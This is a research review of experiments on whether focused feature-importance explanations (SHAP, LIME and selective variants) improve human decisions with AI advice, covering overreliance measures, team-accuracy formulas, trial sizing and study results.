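# Focused AI explanations and the quality of human decisions: the experimental evidence

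## AI advice, explanations and why they were expected to help

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI gives advice on a case and a person makes the decision. For example, a bank's model predicts that an applicant will fail to repay a loan, and a loan officer decides whether to grant it. Common reasons for leaving the decision to a person include legal, ethical and safety concerns, and the hope that the person and the AI together will decide better than either could alone, which researchers call complementary performance. That hope is reasonable when the person knows something the AI does not. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a physician who has information about a patient that the structured health records lack.

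The advice is sometimes wrong, and the person often can't check it on the spot. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, distinguish this setting from the supervision of a high-performing system, where a human watches for malfunctions and can step in. When taking advice, the person treats it as one cue among several and can err by either following or rejecting it. Designers therefore often attach an explanation, an account of why the AI gave this output for this case. The most popular kind is the feature-importance explanation, which shows how much each feature (each piece of information about the case) pushed the output up or down.

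### A loan refusal in four factors

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the risk that an applicant will default, and refuses applicants whose estimated risk is 50% or more. The average risk among applicants is 30%. One applicant's estimated risk is 58%, so the advice is to refuse. A feature-importance explanation starts from the average and adds or subtracts each feature's contribution to reach the estimate: 30 + 18 + 9 + 4 − 3 = 58.

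| Feature | Contribution in points | Risk without it | Advice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +18 | 40% | Grant |
| Debt | +9 | 49% | Grant |
| Short job tenure | +4 | 54% | Refuse |
| Savings | −3 | 61% | Refuse |

The two right-hand columns, which an ordinary feature-importance display doesn't include, show what the bank would decide without each factor. It would grant the loan without either the missed payments or the debt, though only narrowly in the case of the debt. Job tenure raised the risk, but the bank would still refuse the loan without it. An explanation of the refusal could therefore show only the missed payments and the debt instead of all four factors.

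Most models cannot run with a missing value, so explanation methods usually replace a removed value with a default, such as the average. Here, removing the missed payments means giving the applicant an average payment record.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, turn this idea into a definition. A set of features in the applicant's file explains the system's decision if replacing the whole set with default values changes the decision, but replacing any smaller part of the set does not. The loan refusal has exactly two such explanations, the missed payments alone and the debt alone.

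An officer could not work this out from the four contributions without also knowing the threshold. If the threshold moved from 50% to 35%, the contributions would stay the same, but removing the missed payments would leave a risk of 40%, and the applicant would still be refused. The applicant would get the loan only if the missed payments and the debt were both removed, which would lower the risk to 31%. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a more extreme case, a system with three features weighted 10, 6 and 6 in which the feature weighted 10 has no influence on the decision. It adds to the score only when at least one of the others is present, and by then the score has already reached the threshold.

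They also warn that the shortest explanation is not always the best. Suppose a system warns a man that he has a high risk of heart attack, and would not have done so if he were a woman. His sex is a complete explanation in one factor, but he can't act on it. A longer list of daily habits would be more useful to him. What to leave out depends on what the reader has to do next, which differs between a loan officer judging whether to trust a refusal and an applicant trying to reverse one.

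In the loan example, the contributions simply add up, so subtracting 18 points gives the risk without the missed payments. In most modern models, the features interact. Debt might matter more, for example, if someone has already missed payments. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced a method for explaining such models, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the features of the case one at a time and records how far the prediction moves at each step. Because the size of a step depends on which features came before it, SHAP averages over the possible orders, following a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. The contributions still add up to the output, but subtracting one of them no longer reliably gives the output without that feature. Finding that output requires rerunning the model.

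*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the other widely used method. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, for example a film review with some of its words deleted at random, and collects the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe how the model behaves on cases similar to this one and may be quite wrong about its behaviour elsewhere.

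LIME limits how many features it shows because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, nobody can make sense of a prediction from hundreds of weights. So even a standard explanation includes only some of the features. They are selected by their weight in the model, which may have little to do with what the person needs for the decision.

### Choosing what to show

Much of the case for selecting the content of explanations differently goes back to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of the philosophy and psychology of explanation. Miller observes that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and instead pick one or two causes out of very many. A story of a fatal car accident, only a few paragraphs long, contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, but anyone retelling it will mention only a handful. When asked why the Challenger space shuttle exploded,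 people cite the faulty seals and leave out the oxygen in the atmosphere, which the explosion also needed but which is present at every launch.

People give selective explanations for two reasons. First, someone who asks why something happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than a particular alternative, so only the difference between the two is of interest. Second, an explanation is part of a conversation, and speakers leave out what they think the listener already knows, in keeping with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a contribution should be no more informative than required. Miller adds that surplus detail does harm, because the less relevant parts of an explanation can dilute the ones that matter. By this standard, a loan officer who wonders why the advice is "refuse" rather than "grant" should be told about the missed payments and the debt, and perhaps only about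 whichever of them the officer had overlooked.

Experimenters have used these ideas to design several kinds of focused explanation, which would not all pick out the same factors in the loan case. One kind shows the factors people consider relevant. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collect people's opinions on a small sample of cases, train a simple model to predict which features they would find relevant in new cases, and emphasise those features. Loan officers who consider steady employment very important would see job tenure emphasised, even though it cannot reverse this refusal.

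A focused explanation can instead point to information that the person lacks. Guo and colleagues reason that any information people already use must affect their decisions. If officers' past decisions closely track missed payments but hardly vary with debt, then debt is the information the AI can add. Their method, ILIV-SHAP, adapts SHAP to divide among the features the value that the prediction could add to people's existing decisions, rather than the prediction itself.

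Another approach starts from the answer the person is likely to give. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, call explanations "unilateral" when they list everything in favour of the AI's choice and ignore what the user thinks. In their alternative, a second model predicts what an average person would choose, and the explanation covers only the points on which that choice and the AI's differ. If most officers would grant the loan because they notice the savings and overlook the debt, the explanation would be about the debt. The researchers expected such explanations to teach people more because they address a gap in knowledge and are shorter and easier to take in.

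The last kind shows only part of a full explanation. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) used it in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* to make people think for themselves. An officer might see only the bar for missed payments and have to search the file for the other factors that counted. This is nearly the opposite of Miller's purpose for a good conversational explanation, which is to close the gap in the listener's knowledge.

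Emphasising some factors is a different intervention from removing the rest. In the loan case, a designer could print all four bars with two in strong colour, or print only two bars. Lai and colleagues note that hiding features gives the lightest display but loses information about how the model works, while greying them out keeps that information in view. Hiding features can also make an explanation one-sided. A loan explanation cut down to missed payments and debt omits savings, the only factor in the applicant's favour. An experiment that finds a benefit from greying factors out does not show that removing them would help as much.

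### Catching errors or lending credibility

The people who developed these methods expected explanations to help users judge predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor compares these reasons with their own medical knowledge and accepts or rejects the prediction accordingly. Lundberg and Lee likewise wrote that interpreting a model correctly "engenders appropriate user trust", meaning that people would trust good predictions more and bad ones less.

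Some examples of explanations exposing a model's flaws are persuasive. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. The researchers also cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number predicted the outcome. This kind of problem is much easier to notice in a list of the model's reasons than from its predictions alone.

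In theory, it is unclear why such a list should help. A SHAP or LIME explanation is calculated from the features of the case and the model's output. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that someone who already has both, and who could reason perfectly about them, would learn nothing new from the explanation. An explanation can therefore help only if people do not make full use of the information they already have. They surely don't, so an explanation has to make that information easier to use.

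Ease is also the main argument for focused explanations. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking advice against accepting it. An explanation of an answer about a text changes little if checking it takes as much effort as reading the text, but if it makes checking much easier, people should check more and accept fewer errors. Two bars take less effort to read than four, but reading bars is the easy part of an officer's work. Finding out whether the missed payments happened may take a phone call to another bank, and a focused explanation could show the officer which call to make.

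The rival expectation is that any explanation makes advice look more credible, whatever its content. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people form general rules about when to follow the AI and seldom analyse each explanation. The presence of an explanation may be enough to satisfy such a rule. Lai and colleagues describe a similar shortcut, in which people who lack the motivation or ability to examine an explanation assume that a system that can explain itself deserves trust. Routine work encourages these shortcuts, because saving effort is sensible when someone makes many similar decisions, each with little at stake and little feedback.

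In more recent work, Matschak and colleagues accept that explanations can support critical evaluation, but think they may also raise people's trust in the AI's competence and shift the feeling of responsibility towards it, even when people read the explanation properly. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, raises a related worry that the fluency of reasons written by language models can make a wrong output seem believable. An early hint of the effect came from Ribeiro and colleagues, who mentioned when making the case for LIME that explanations had increased people's acceptance of film recommendations. They counted this as a point in favour of explanations.

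Miller's observations do not establish that focused explanations help, because people mostly explain things to be understood and believed. Lai and colleagues concede that people rarely explain their reasoning to help a listener find its flaws. Miller suggests that simpler explanations may increase trust because people are more likely to understand and accept them. Showing only the factors that people consider relevant could also remove the clue they need to spot a faulty model. "Posting" and the patient's ID number exposed the faulty models because both were irrelevant, and a filter for relevance would make them less prominent. To help people find a model's errors, Lai and colleagues instead propose selecting features that people would find abnormal.

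Under both expectations, explanations lead people to follow correct advice more often. The expectations differ on wrong advice. For example, the missed payments in the loan file might belong to another customer with the same name. If explanations work as their inventors hoped, officers who see the bar for missed payments will check the record and overturn the refusal more often than officers who see only the advice and the 58%. If explanations mainly make advice seem more credible, they will overturn it less often. Focused explanations could strengthen either effect. An officer who sees only two bars has less to check and can find the false one more easily, but if the savings bar has been removed, nothing on the screen gives the officer a reason to hesitate.

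## Telling better judgment from greater deference

To tell whether an explanation improves people's judgment or makes them defer more to the AI, an experimenter has to look separately at the cases where the AI's advice was right and the cases where it was wrong. The total number of correct decisions can rise either way. If loan officers make fewer mistakes after the bank adds an explanation, they may be catching more of the AI's errors, or they may just be following the AI more often, which helps when the AI is usually right.

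### Two explanations with the same accuracy

Take a task with two options, such as granting or refusing a loan. Let p be the AI's accuracy, c the share of right advice that people follow, and w the share of wrong advice that they follow, which is their overreliance. A final decision can be correct in two ways. Either the advice is right and the person follows it, which happens in p × c of all cases, or the advice is wrong and the person rejects it, which happens in (1 − p) × (1 − w) of them. The share of correct final decisions, or team accuracy, is the sum:

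team accuracy = p·c + (1 − p)(1 − w)

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. Officers who see no explanation follow 85% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, so their team accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 78%. The bank then tries two explanations, A and B.

| | Right advice followed (c) | Wrong advice followed (w) | Team accuracy if the AI is 80% accurate | Team accuracy if the AI is 60% accurate |
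|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 50% | 78% | 71% |
| Explanation A | 95% | 70% | 82% | 69% |
| Explanation B | 85% | 30% | 82% | 79% |

With an AI that is 80% accurate, both explanations raise team accuracy to 82%. Explanation A does so by making officers defer more, to right and wrong advice alike, and explanation B by helping them catch the AI's errors. In 100 decisions, officers make 18 mistakes with either explanation. With A, they accept 14 pieces of wrong advice and reject 4 pieces of right advice. With B, they accept 6 pieces of wrong advice and reject 12 pieces of right advice. If the bank employs officers mainly to stop the AI's errors, A is worse than no explanation, because officers without one accept only 10 pieces of wrong advice.

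The two explanations also lead to different team accuracy if the AI gets worse, for example because a recession changes who applies for loans. If the AI is right 60% of the time, team accuracy is 79% with B and 69% with A, and A's figure is lower than with no explanation. In general, an explanation changes team accuracy by p times the rise in c, minus (1 − p) times the rise in w. A raises c by 10 points and w by 20, so it helps only while the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

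This calculation holds c and w fixed as the AI gets worse, but with real officers they might change. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people relied too much on a capable AI and too little on a weaker one. Officers who noticed the extra errors would presumably reject more advice, but many never learn which of their refusals were mistakes.

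*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found something close to explanation A. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw the model's separate conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, each with a written explanation. Team accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second. The second group followed more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) and also more of the wrong advice (64.6% against 56.2%), which is almost what would happen if people simply agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

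The researchers chose the listings so that agreement between the two partial verdicts was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Participants still treated agreement as proof that the advice was right, and when the verdicts disagreed they behaved as before. The evidence on wrong advice is weaker than the evidence on right advice, because only a quarter of the decisions involved wrong advice. A test across all four groups found clear differences in how people treated right advice (p = 0.0008) but detected none for wrong advice (p = 0.218). When the groups were pooled, partial verdicts reduced the share of errors people caught from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.04). All four groups would have done better by following every piece of advice, which would have made 75% of their decisions correct.

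The formula fails when there are more than two options. Suppose the officer can grant the loan, refuse it or ask for a guarantor. An officer who rightly rejects the advice to refuse can still choose wrongly between the other two, so catching an AI error helps less than it does with two options. The second term must then be multiplied by the share of these rejections that end in the right answer. If that share is a half and the AI is 80% accurate, team accuracy is 73% with no explanation, 79% with A and 75% with B.

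### How much people rely and how well

Schoeffer and colleagues offer a general way to separate the two effects. They distinguish how much people rely on the AI from how well they do so, because the same amount of reliance can produce very different results. For example, an AI might be right in seven cases out of ten, and a person might follow its advice in seven. The person gets all ten decisions right if the three rejected recommendations are the AI's three errors, but only four right if all three were correct.

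Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong will follow both at the same rate. If p is the AI's accuracy, their expected accuracy is (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × reliance, which rises with reliance whenever the AI is right more than half the time. The benchmark for each arm of the loan example is the accuracy officers would reach by following the same amount of advice at random.

| | Reliance | Accuracy if officers followed that much advice at random | Actual team accuracy | Gain from telling right from wrong |
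|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 78% | 66.8% | 78% | 11.2 points |
| Explanation A | 90% | 74.0% | 82% | 8.0 points |
| Explanation B | 74% | 64.4% | 82% | 17.6 points |

A adds four points to team accuracy. Officers gain 7.2 points by relying on the advice more, but lose 3.2 because they choose less well which advice to follow. B also adds four points, but officers gain 6.4 by choosing better and lose 2.4 by relying on the advice less.

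The share of right advice followed cannot exceed 100%, so anything that raises the shares of both right and wrong advice followed tends to narrow the gap between them, even if officers' judgment is no worse. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection theory to advice-taking. The theory corrects for this effect by treating readiness to accept advice and the ability to tell right advice from wrong (discrimination) as separate parameters. On its usual scale of discrimination, the officers score about 1.0 with no explanation, 1.1 with A and 1.6 with B, so by this measure A leaves their judgment about where it was.

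Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score, Q, for the quality of reliance. It is 0 if team accuracy is the lowest possible at the observed level of reliance and 1 if it is the highest. The three arms score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so A appears better than no explanation even though officers catch fewer errors with it. Q measures different things depending on whether reliance is below or above the AI's accuracy. At 78% and 74% reliance, it is the share of wrong advice that officers reject, but at 90% it is the share of their rejections that are justified. Officers who see A reject only a tenth of the advice, and six in ten of those rejections are right. For comparing interfaces that lead to very different levels of reliance, c and w are better measures than Q.

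Many papers don't report c and w, but in a two-option task a reader can calculate them from team accuracy, reliance and AI accuracy, which papers often do report. The share of all decisions in which people followed right advice is (team accuracy + reliance + AI accuracy − 1) ÷ 2. Dividing this share by the AI's accuracy gives c. Subtracting it from reliance and dividing the result by the AI's error rate gives w. Schoeffer and colleagues take the figures from a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the AI was right about 67% of the time, participants followed 86% of its advice and 61.5% of their decisions were correct. These participants must have followed about 85% of the right advice and 87% of the wrong advice. In a second group, which had interactive explanations, the figures were 86% and 92%, so neither group could tell good advice from bad.

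Outperforming the AI doesn't prove good judgment either. In the loan example, the AI alone gets 80% right, and officers with A get 82%. In a small sample, that could be luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who follows seven out of ten recommendations at random, from an AI that is right on seven of the ten, has an 18% chance of outperforming it. The chance is 31% for someone who follows a random 95% of the advice from an AI that is 60% accurate over 100 cases. But if the AI is 90% accurate, anyone who follows less than 80% of its advice is certain to do worse than the AI.

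### What people would have decided anyway

The share of right advice followed mixes two kinds of case. An officer who already meant to refuse a loan and then reads the advice to refuse counts as following it, although the advice changed nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before they see the advice, and again afterwards. They define two measures, which use only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ:

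- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept their answer.

Suppose that loan officers are right in 75% of cases on their own, that their errors are unrelated to the AI's, and that they never abandon an answer the AI confirms. When the advice is right, they already agree with it in 75% of cases. To follow right advice 85% of the time, they must switch in 40% of the remaining cases, so relative AI reliance is 40%. When the advice is wrong, they start with the right answer in 75% of cases and must keep it in two-thirds of those to reject half of all wrong advice, so relative self-reliance is 67%. Explanation A raises relative AI reliance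 to 80% and lowers relative self-reliance to 40%. Explanation B leaves relative AI reliance at 40% and raises relative self-reliance to 93%.

*Beyond AI advice* builds team accuracy directly from these quantities. If h is the accuracy of people's first answers, then

team accuracy = h·p + h(1 − p) × relative self-reliance + (1 − h)p × relative AI reliance

A person advised by an AI can decide correctly when both are right, when the person resists bad advice, or when the person accepts a correction. The balance between the last two cases depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Taking more advice improves the result when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can do harm when it is less accurate.

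Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Half saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw the words that LIME picked out as important. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with the highlights and 29.6% without. Relative self-reliance was 69.5% with them and 71.9% without, a difference well within chance. The researchers concluded that the highlights had not simply made people follow the AI more, since that would have lowered relative self-reliance significantly. The data are too imprecise to support that conclusion. With a standard error of about four points, the result is compatible with a ten-point drop in relative self-reliance, about as large as the rise in relative AI reliance.

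In other experiments, the two measures have moved in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, and to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images, and explanations shown alongside confidence scores had the reverse effect, making participants stick to their own right answers more often and accept correction less often. By itself, this general suspicion of the AI is no better a sign of judgment than deference is.

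Asking for a first answer has drawbacks. People may anchor on it, and having to give one makes them think about the case before they see the advice, which many real workplaces do not require. The measures also leave out every case in which the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases deliberately, arguing that someone who then finds the right answer is relying on neither the AI nor their own first answer. This is a serious gap in an evaluation of explanations. For example, if a loan applicant's file wrongly includes another customer's missed payments, the officer and the AI may both initially favour refusing the loan. If the explanation then leads the officer to check the record and grant the loan, w will count the caught error, but relative self-reliance will not.

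Researchers have not agreed on which measures to use. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 reported overreliance, only 8 reported underreliance and 10 reported relative AI reliance. Researchers also define the same measure differently. This report defines overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people follow, which is 50% for the officers without an explanation. Raees and Papangelis divide the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements, which gives 14% for the same officers. Schoeffer and colleagues say people overrely when their total reliance exceeds the AI's accuracy. By that definition these officers do not overrely, because they follow 78% of the advice of an AI that is 80% accurate.

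"Appropriate reliance" is just as ambiguous. Mishra and colleagues use it to mean that the final decision was correct, so their finding that written explanations increased appropriate reliance means only that team accuracy rose. They say explicitly that people did not get better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Trust ratings

Experimenters often ask people how much they trust the AI, which is easier than any of these methods. But a single rating for the whole session measures someone's overall attitude to the system. It can't show whether they treated right and wrong advice differently, as good judgment requires.

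People can even give higher ratings to the worse explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed 65 people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Each participant saw two kinds of explanation in turn, a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised and a set of four photographs of meals it considered similar. They trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 63% preferred them. But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the photographs. When it was right, the figures were close, at 81% and 78%. The formula gives team accuracies of 73% and 74%, so comparing accuracy alone would not have shown how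 much worse people did with the lists when the advice was wrong, either.

The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results. They also asked 183 other people to predict what the AI would say, a test designers sometimes use to check whether an explanation makes a model understandable. Participants predicted correctly 64% of the time with either explanation, so this test alone would have shown no difference in performance. This time they trusted the photographs more.

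Trust can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In the hotel review experiment, the highlighted words raised relative AI reliance by nine points, but average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without them and 4.40 with them. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who relied heavily on AI but said they had little trust in it, citing its invented facts and weak mathematics. An officer with 40 files to clear by the end of the day might also rely heavily on an AI they have little trust in.

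*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people who trusted the AI more followed it more often overall, with differences in trust accounting for 18% of the variation. But the relationship was negative within each group of people who saw the same kind of explanation, although in one group it was too weak to rule out chance. The positive relationship must therefore have come from differences between the groups, so it would be a poor guide to how a particular person using a particular interface will behave. Trust ratings are still useful because people may refuse to use a system they distrust, but the ratings don't measure whether people reject the right advice.

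### What to compare a focused explanation with

If people make fewer errors with a focused explanation, the advice itself may have helped, any explanation might have done as well, or people may simply have had less to read. To separate these possibilities, a trial needs to randomly assign participants to five arms.

| Arm | What the officer sees | What comparing it with the focused explanation shows |
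|---|---|---|
| Person alone | The file | Whether the officer needs the AI at all |
| Confidence score | The file, the advice and the AI's probability that it is right | Whether any explanation is worth adding |
| Full explanation | The same, plus the bars for all features | Whether leaving factors out helps |
| Focused explanation | The same, plus the bars for the selected features | |
| Random subset | The same, plus equally many bars picked at random | Whether it matters which factors are left |

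Comparisons with the first arm, where people decide alone, tend to show the largest difference. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that people were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with advice and 74% with advice and an explanation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that some researchers ask only whether the team beats the person alone. Explanations A and B would both pass that test, with 82% against 75% for the person alone. The arm is still needed to tell whether the team outperforms both the person and the AI. Fok and Weld (2023) write in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations seldom achieve this.

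One arm should test confidence scores because they are easy to provide and can be very effective. Suppose one AI is 85% accurate but equally confident about everything. Another is 80% accurate, but it is confident in 60% of cases, where it is right 95% of the time, and unsure in the rest. An officer who is right 75% of the time does best by always following the first AI, which gives 85%. With the second, the officer can follow the confident advice and decide the other cases alone, which gives 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 75% = 87%. This assumes that the officer is also right 75% of the time on the unsure cases, which may be optimistic if those cases are hard for everyone. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives the general result that an AI's ability to signal its own errors can matter as much as its accuracy, or more. The score should appear in all four arms with advice. If only the officers with explanations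 saw it, it would be unclear whether the score or the explanation had helped them.

Designers are most likely to skip the random-subset arm. Without it, a benefit from showing two bars instead of four could be due to brevity alone, in which case the bank would not need a clever method for choosing the bars. The control works poorly when there are few features, because the random subset overlaps too much with the focused one. In the loan example, two bars picked at random from the four will on average include one of the two in the focused explanation. If both explanations show five words from a 50-word review, they will share half a word on average. The two arms should also look the same, so if the focused explanation greys out the other factors, the random one should too.

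### How many decisions a trial needs

Overreliance shows up only in decisions on wrong advice, so these determine the size of the trial. Suppose the designer expects a focused explanation to reduce overreliance from 44% to 32%, about the fall that Lai and colleagues found in one experiment with some 40 people per arm. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, with the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

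(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.44 × 0.56 + 0.32 × 0.68) ÷ 0.12² ≈ 253 decisions

This holds only if the decisions are independent, and decisions made by the same person are not. Someone who accepts the first piece of wrong advice is more likely to accept the next. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the number of decisions must be multiplied by 1 + 0.2 × (m − 1), where m is the number of cases with wrong advice that each person sees.

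| Wrong cases per person | Decisions on wrong advice per arm | People per arm | Total cases per person if the AI is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 253 | 5 |
| 2 | 304 | 152 | 10 |
| 10 | 709 | 71 | 50 |

If each participant sees ten wrong cases, 71 people per arm are enough, but each has to work through 50 files. Experimenters often shorten the session by including more errors than the AI would normally make. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate but selected reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. This is efficient, but the team accuracy measured this way applies to an AI that is right half the time. Explanation A would look harmful in such an experiment, with a team accuracy of 62.5% against 67.5% for no explanation, although it improves decisions when the AI is 80% accurate. Experimenters can correct for this by estimating c and w in the experiment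 and putting the AI's real accuracy into the formula. Even then, participants who see an error in every second case may become more suspicious of the AI than an officer who sees one in five.

Seventy-one people per arm is also close to a minimum. Comparing the focused explanation with three other arms raises the risk of a false positive, and the simplest correction for this increases the required number to 95 per arm. The gap between a focused explanation and a random subset may be smaller than 12 points, since both are short. If overreliance fell only from 44% to 38%, each arm would need about 295 people for a single comparison.

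A trial this size still cannot show that the explanation improved decisions. When the AI is 80% accurate, a 12-point fall in overreliance adds 2.4 points to team accuracy, but the gain is cancelled if people follow just 3 points less of the right advice. If the true rate of following right advice is 85% in both arms, the trial would need about 386 people per arm to rule out a 3-point drop with the same power, using a one-sided test and 40 cases per person in which the AI is right. Showing that officers have not become too suspicious therefore takes several times as many people as showing that they catch more errors.

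Mishra and colleagues had 60 people per group, each judging 16 cars, and calculated that they could reliably detect a difference of about 6 points in team accuracy between two groups. They found almost no variation in accuracy from person to person, but this does not show that the correlation of 0.2 is too cautious. A person who tends to follow the AI gains accuracy when the advice is right and loses it when the advice is wrong, so people can differ a good deal in how much they follow it and still end up with similar accuracy. A designer would do better to estimate the correlation from a pilot, using only the cases where the advice is wrong.

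The cars varied far more in difficulty than the participants did in accuracy. Lai and colleagues had the same problem with a fixed set of 20 film reviews, where mistakes clustered on two. Showing the same cases in every arm prevents differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison, but the result may still depend on a few unusual cases. If all 71 people see the same ten errors, the trial has 710 decisions but only ten examples of the AI being wrong. It is better to draw each person's cases at random from a larger pool, as Mishra and colleagues did with 64 listings, 16 of them with wrong advice.

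## What feature-importance explanations do to decisions

Adding a feature-importance explanation has usually changed people's accuracy very little when they already see the AI's advice and its confidence score. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the largest experiments on the question, which compared several kinds of explanation with the confidence score alone, using more than 1,600 crowd workers. In earlier studies, the AI was much better at the task than the people it advised, so people could improve simply by copying it. The researchers therefore chose cases on which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate and each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

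### An AI about as good as the people it advises

Some participants judged whether each of 50 reviews, of either beers or books, was mostly positive or mostly negative. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right on 84% of them, close to the 87% (beers) and 85% (books) that people scored alone in a pilot. Other participants answered 20 reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, each with four answer choices. The AI got 65% of these right, and people in the pilot got 67%.

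Participants earned money for every right answer. On the reviews, they also earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they could not reach by copying the AI. After each answer, they learned whether it was right, feedback that loan officers seldom get.

About 100 people worked under each of these conditions:

- They worked alone.
- They saw the AI's advice and its confidence score.
- They also saw an explanation of the AI's top answer. For the reviews, LIME picked out the words that counted most towards that answer, and the interface highlighted them in the text.
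- They saw an explanation of each of the AI's top two answers, in different colours.
- They saw an adaptive explanation, which covered only the top answer when the AI was confident and both answers when it was not. On the reviews, the dividing line was the AI's median confidence, about 89%.

In one example, the AI wrongly advised, with 62.7% confidence, that a book review was positive. Because the confidence was low, the adaptive explanation marked both the review's most positive sentence and its most negative one, giving the reader a reason to doubt the advice.

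The researchers also tested a version of the adaptive explanation in which one of them had chosen the highlighted phrases by hand. They found no automatic method that could explain the LSAT answers sensibly, so one of them wrote all the explanations for that task. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list the average accuracy in each condition:

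| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Advice and confidence score | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| Same, with the top answer explained | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
| Same, with the top two answers explained | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| Same, with adaptive explanations by LIME | 88% | 92% | – |
| Same, with adaptive explanations by a researcher | 89.5% | 91% | 70% |

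Every group with advice outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, which is complementary performance. But the confidence score was enough to achieve this, and no explanation was significantly better than the score on any task. For the beer reviews, this is fairly strong evidence that the highlights did not help. Individual scores had a standard deviation of only 5 or 6 points, so with 100 people per group, the effect of explaining the top answer probably lies between −2.5 and +0.5 points. LSAT scores varied about twice as much, so explanations could still have raised them by two or three points.

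### Why the confidence score was hard to beat

The AI made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. It was therefore right on 96% of the more confident half and 72% of the other half. On the beer reviews, people without an AI were 82% accurate. Someone with that accuracy who followed the AI on the confident half and decided the rest alone would score 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 82% = 89%, the same as the group shown the confidence score.

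This match doesn't prove that people used the rule, since the reviews on which the AI had low confidence may also have been harder for people. But some participants described something similar. Of the 409 people whose comments the researchers analysed, 90 mentioned using the confidence score and 24 named a cut-off below which they distrusted the advice. The average cut-off was 83% for beer reviews and 89% for book reviews.

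An explanation could have improved on this in two ways. It could have revealed the AI's one high-confidence mistake, which would have added at most two points to team accuracy because it was one review in 50. It could also have helped people identify the seven wrong recommendations among the 25 less confident ones. This could have raised accuracy more, but the highlights did not produce that gain.

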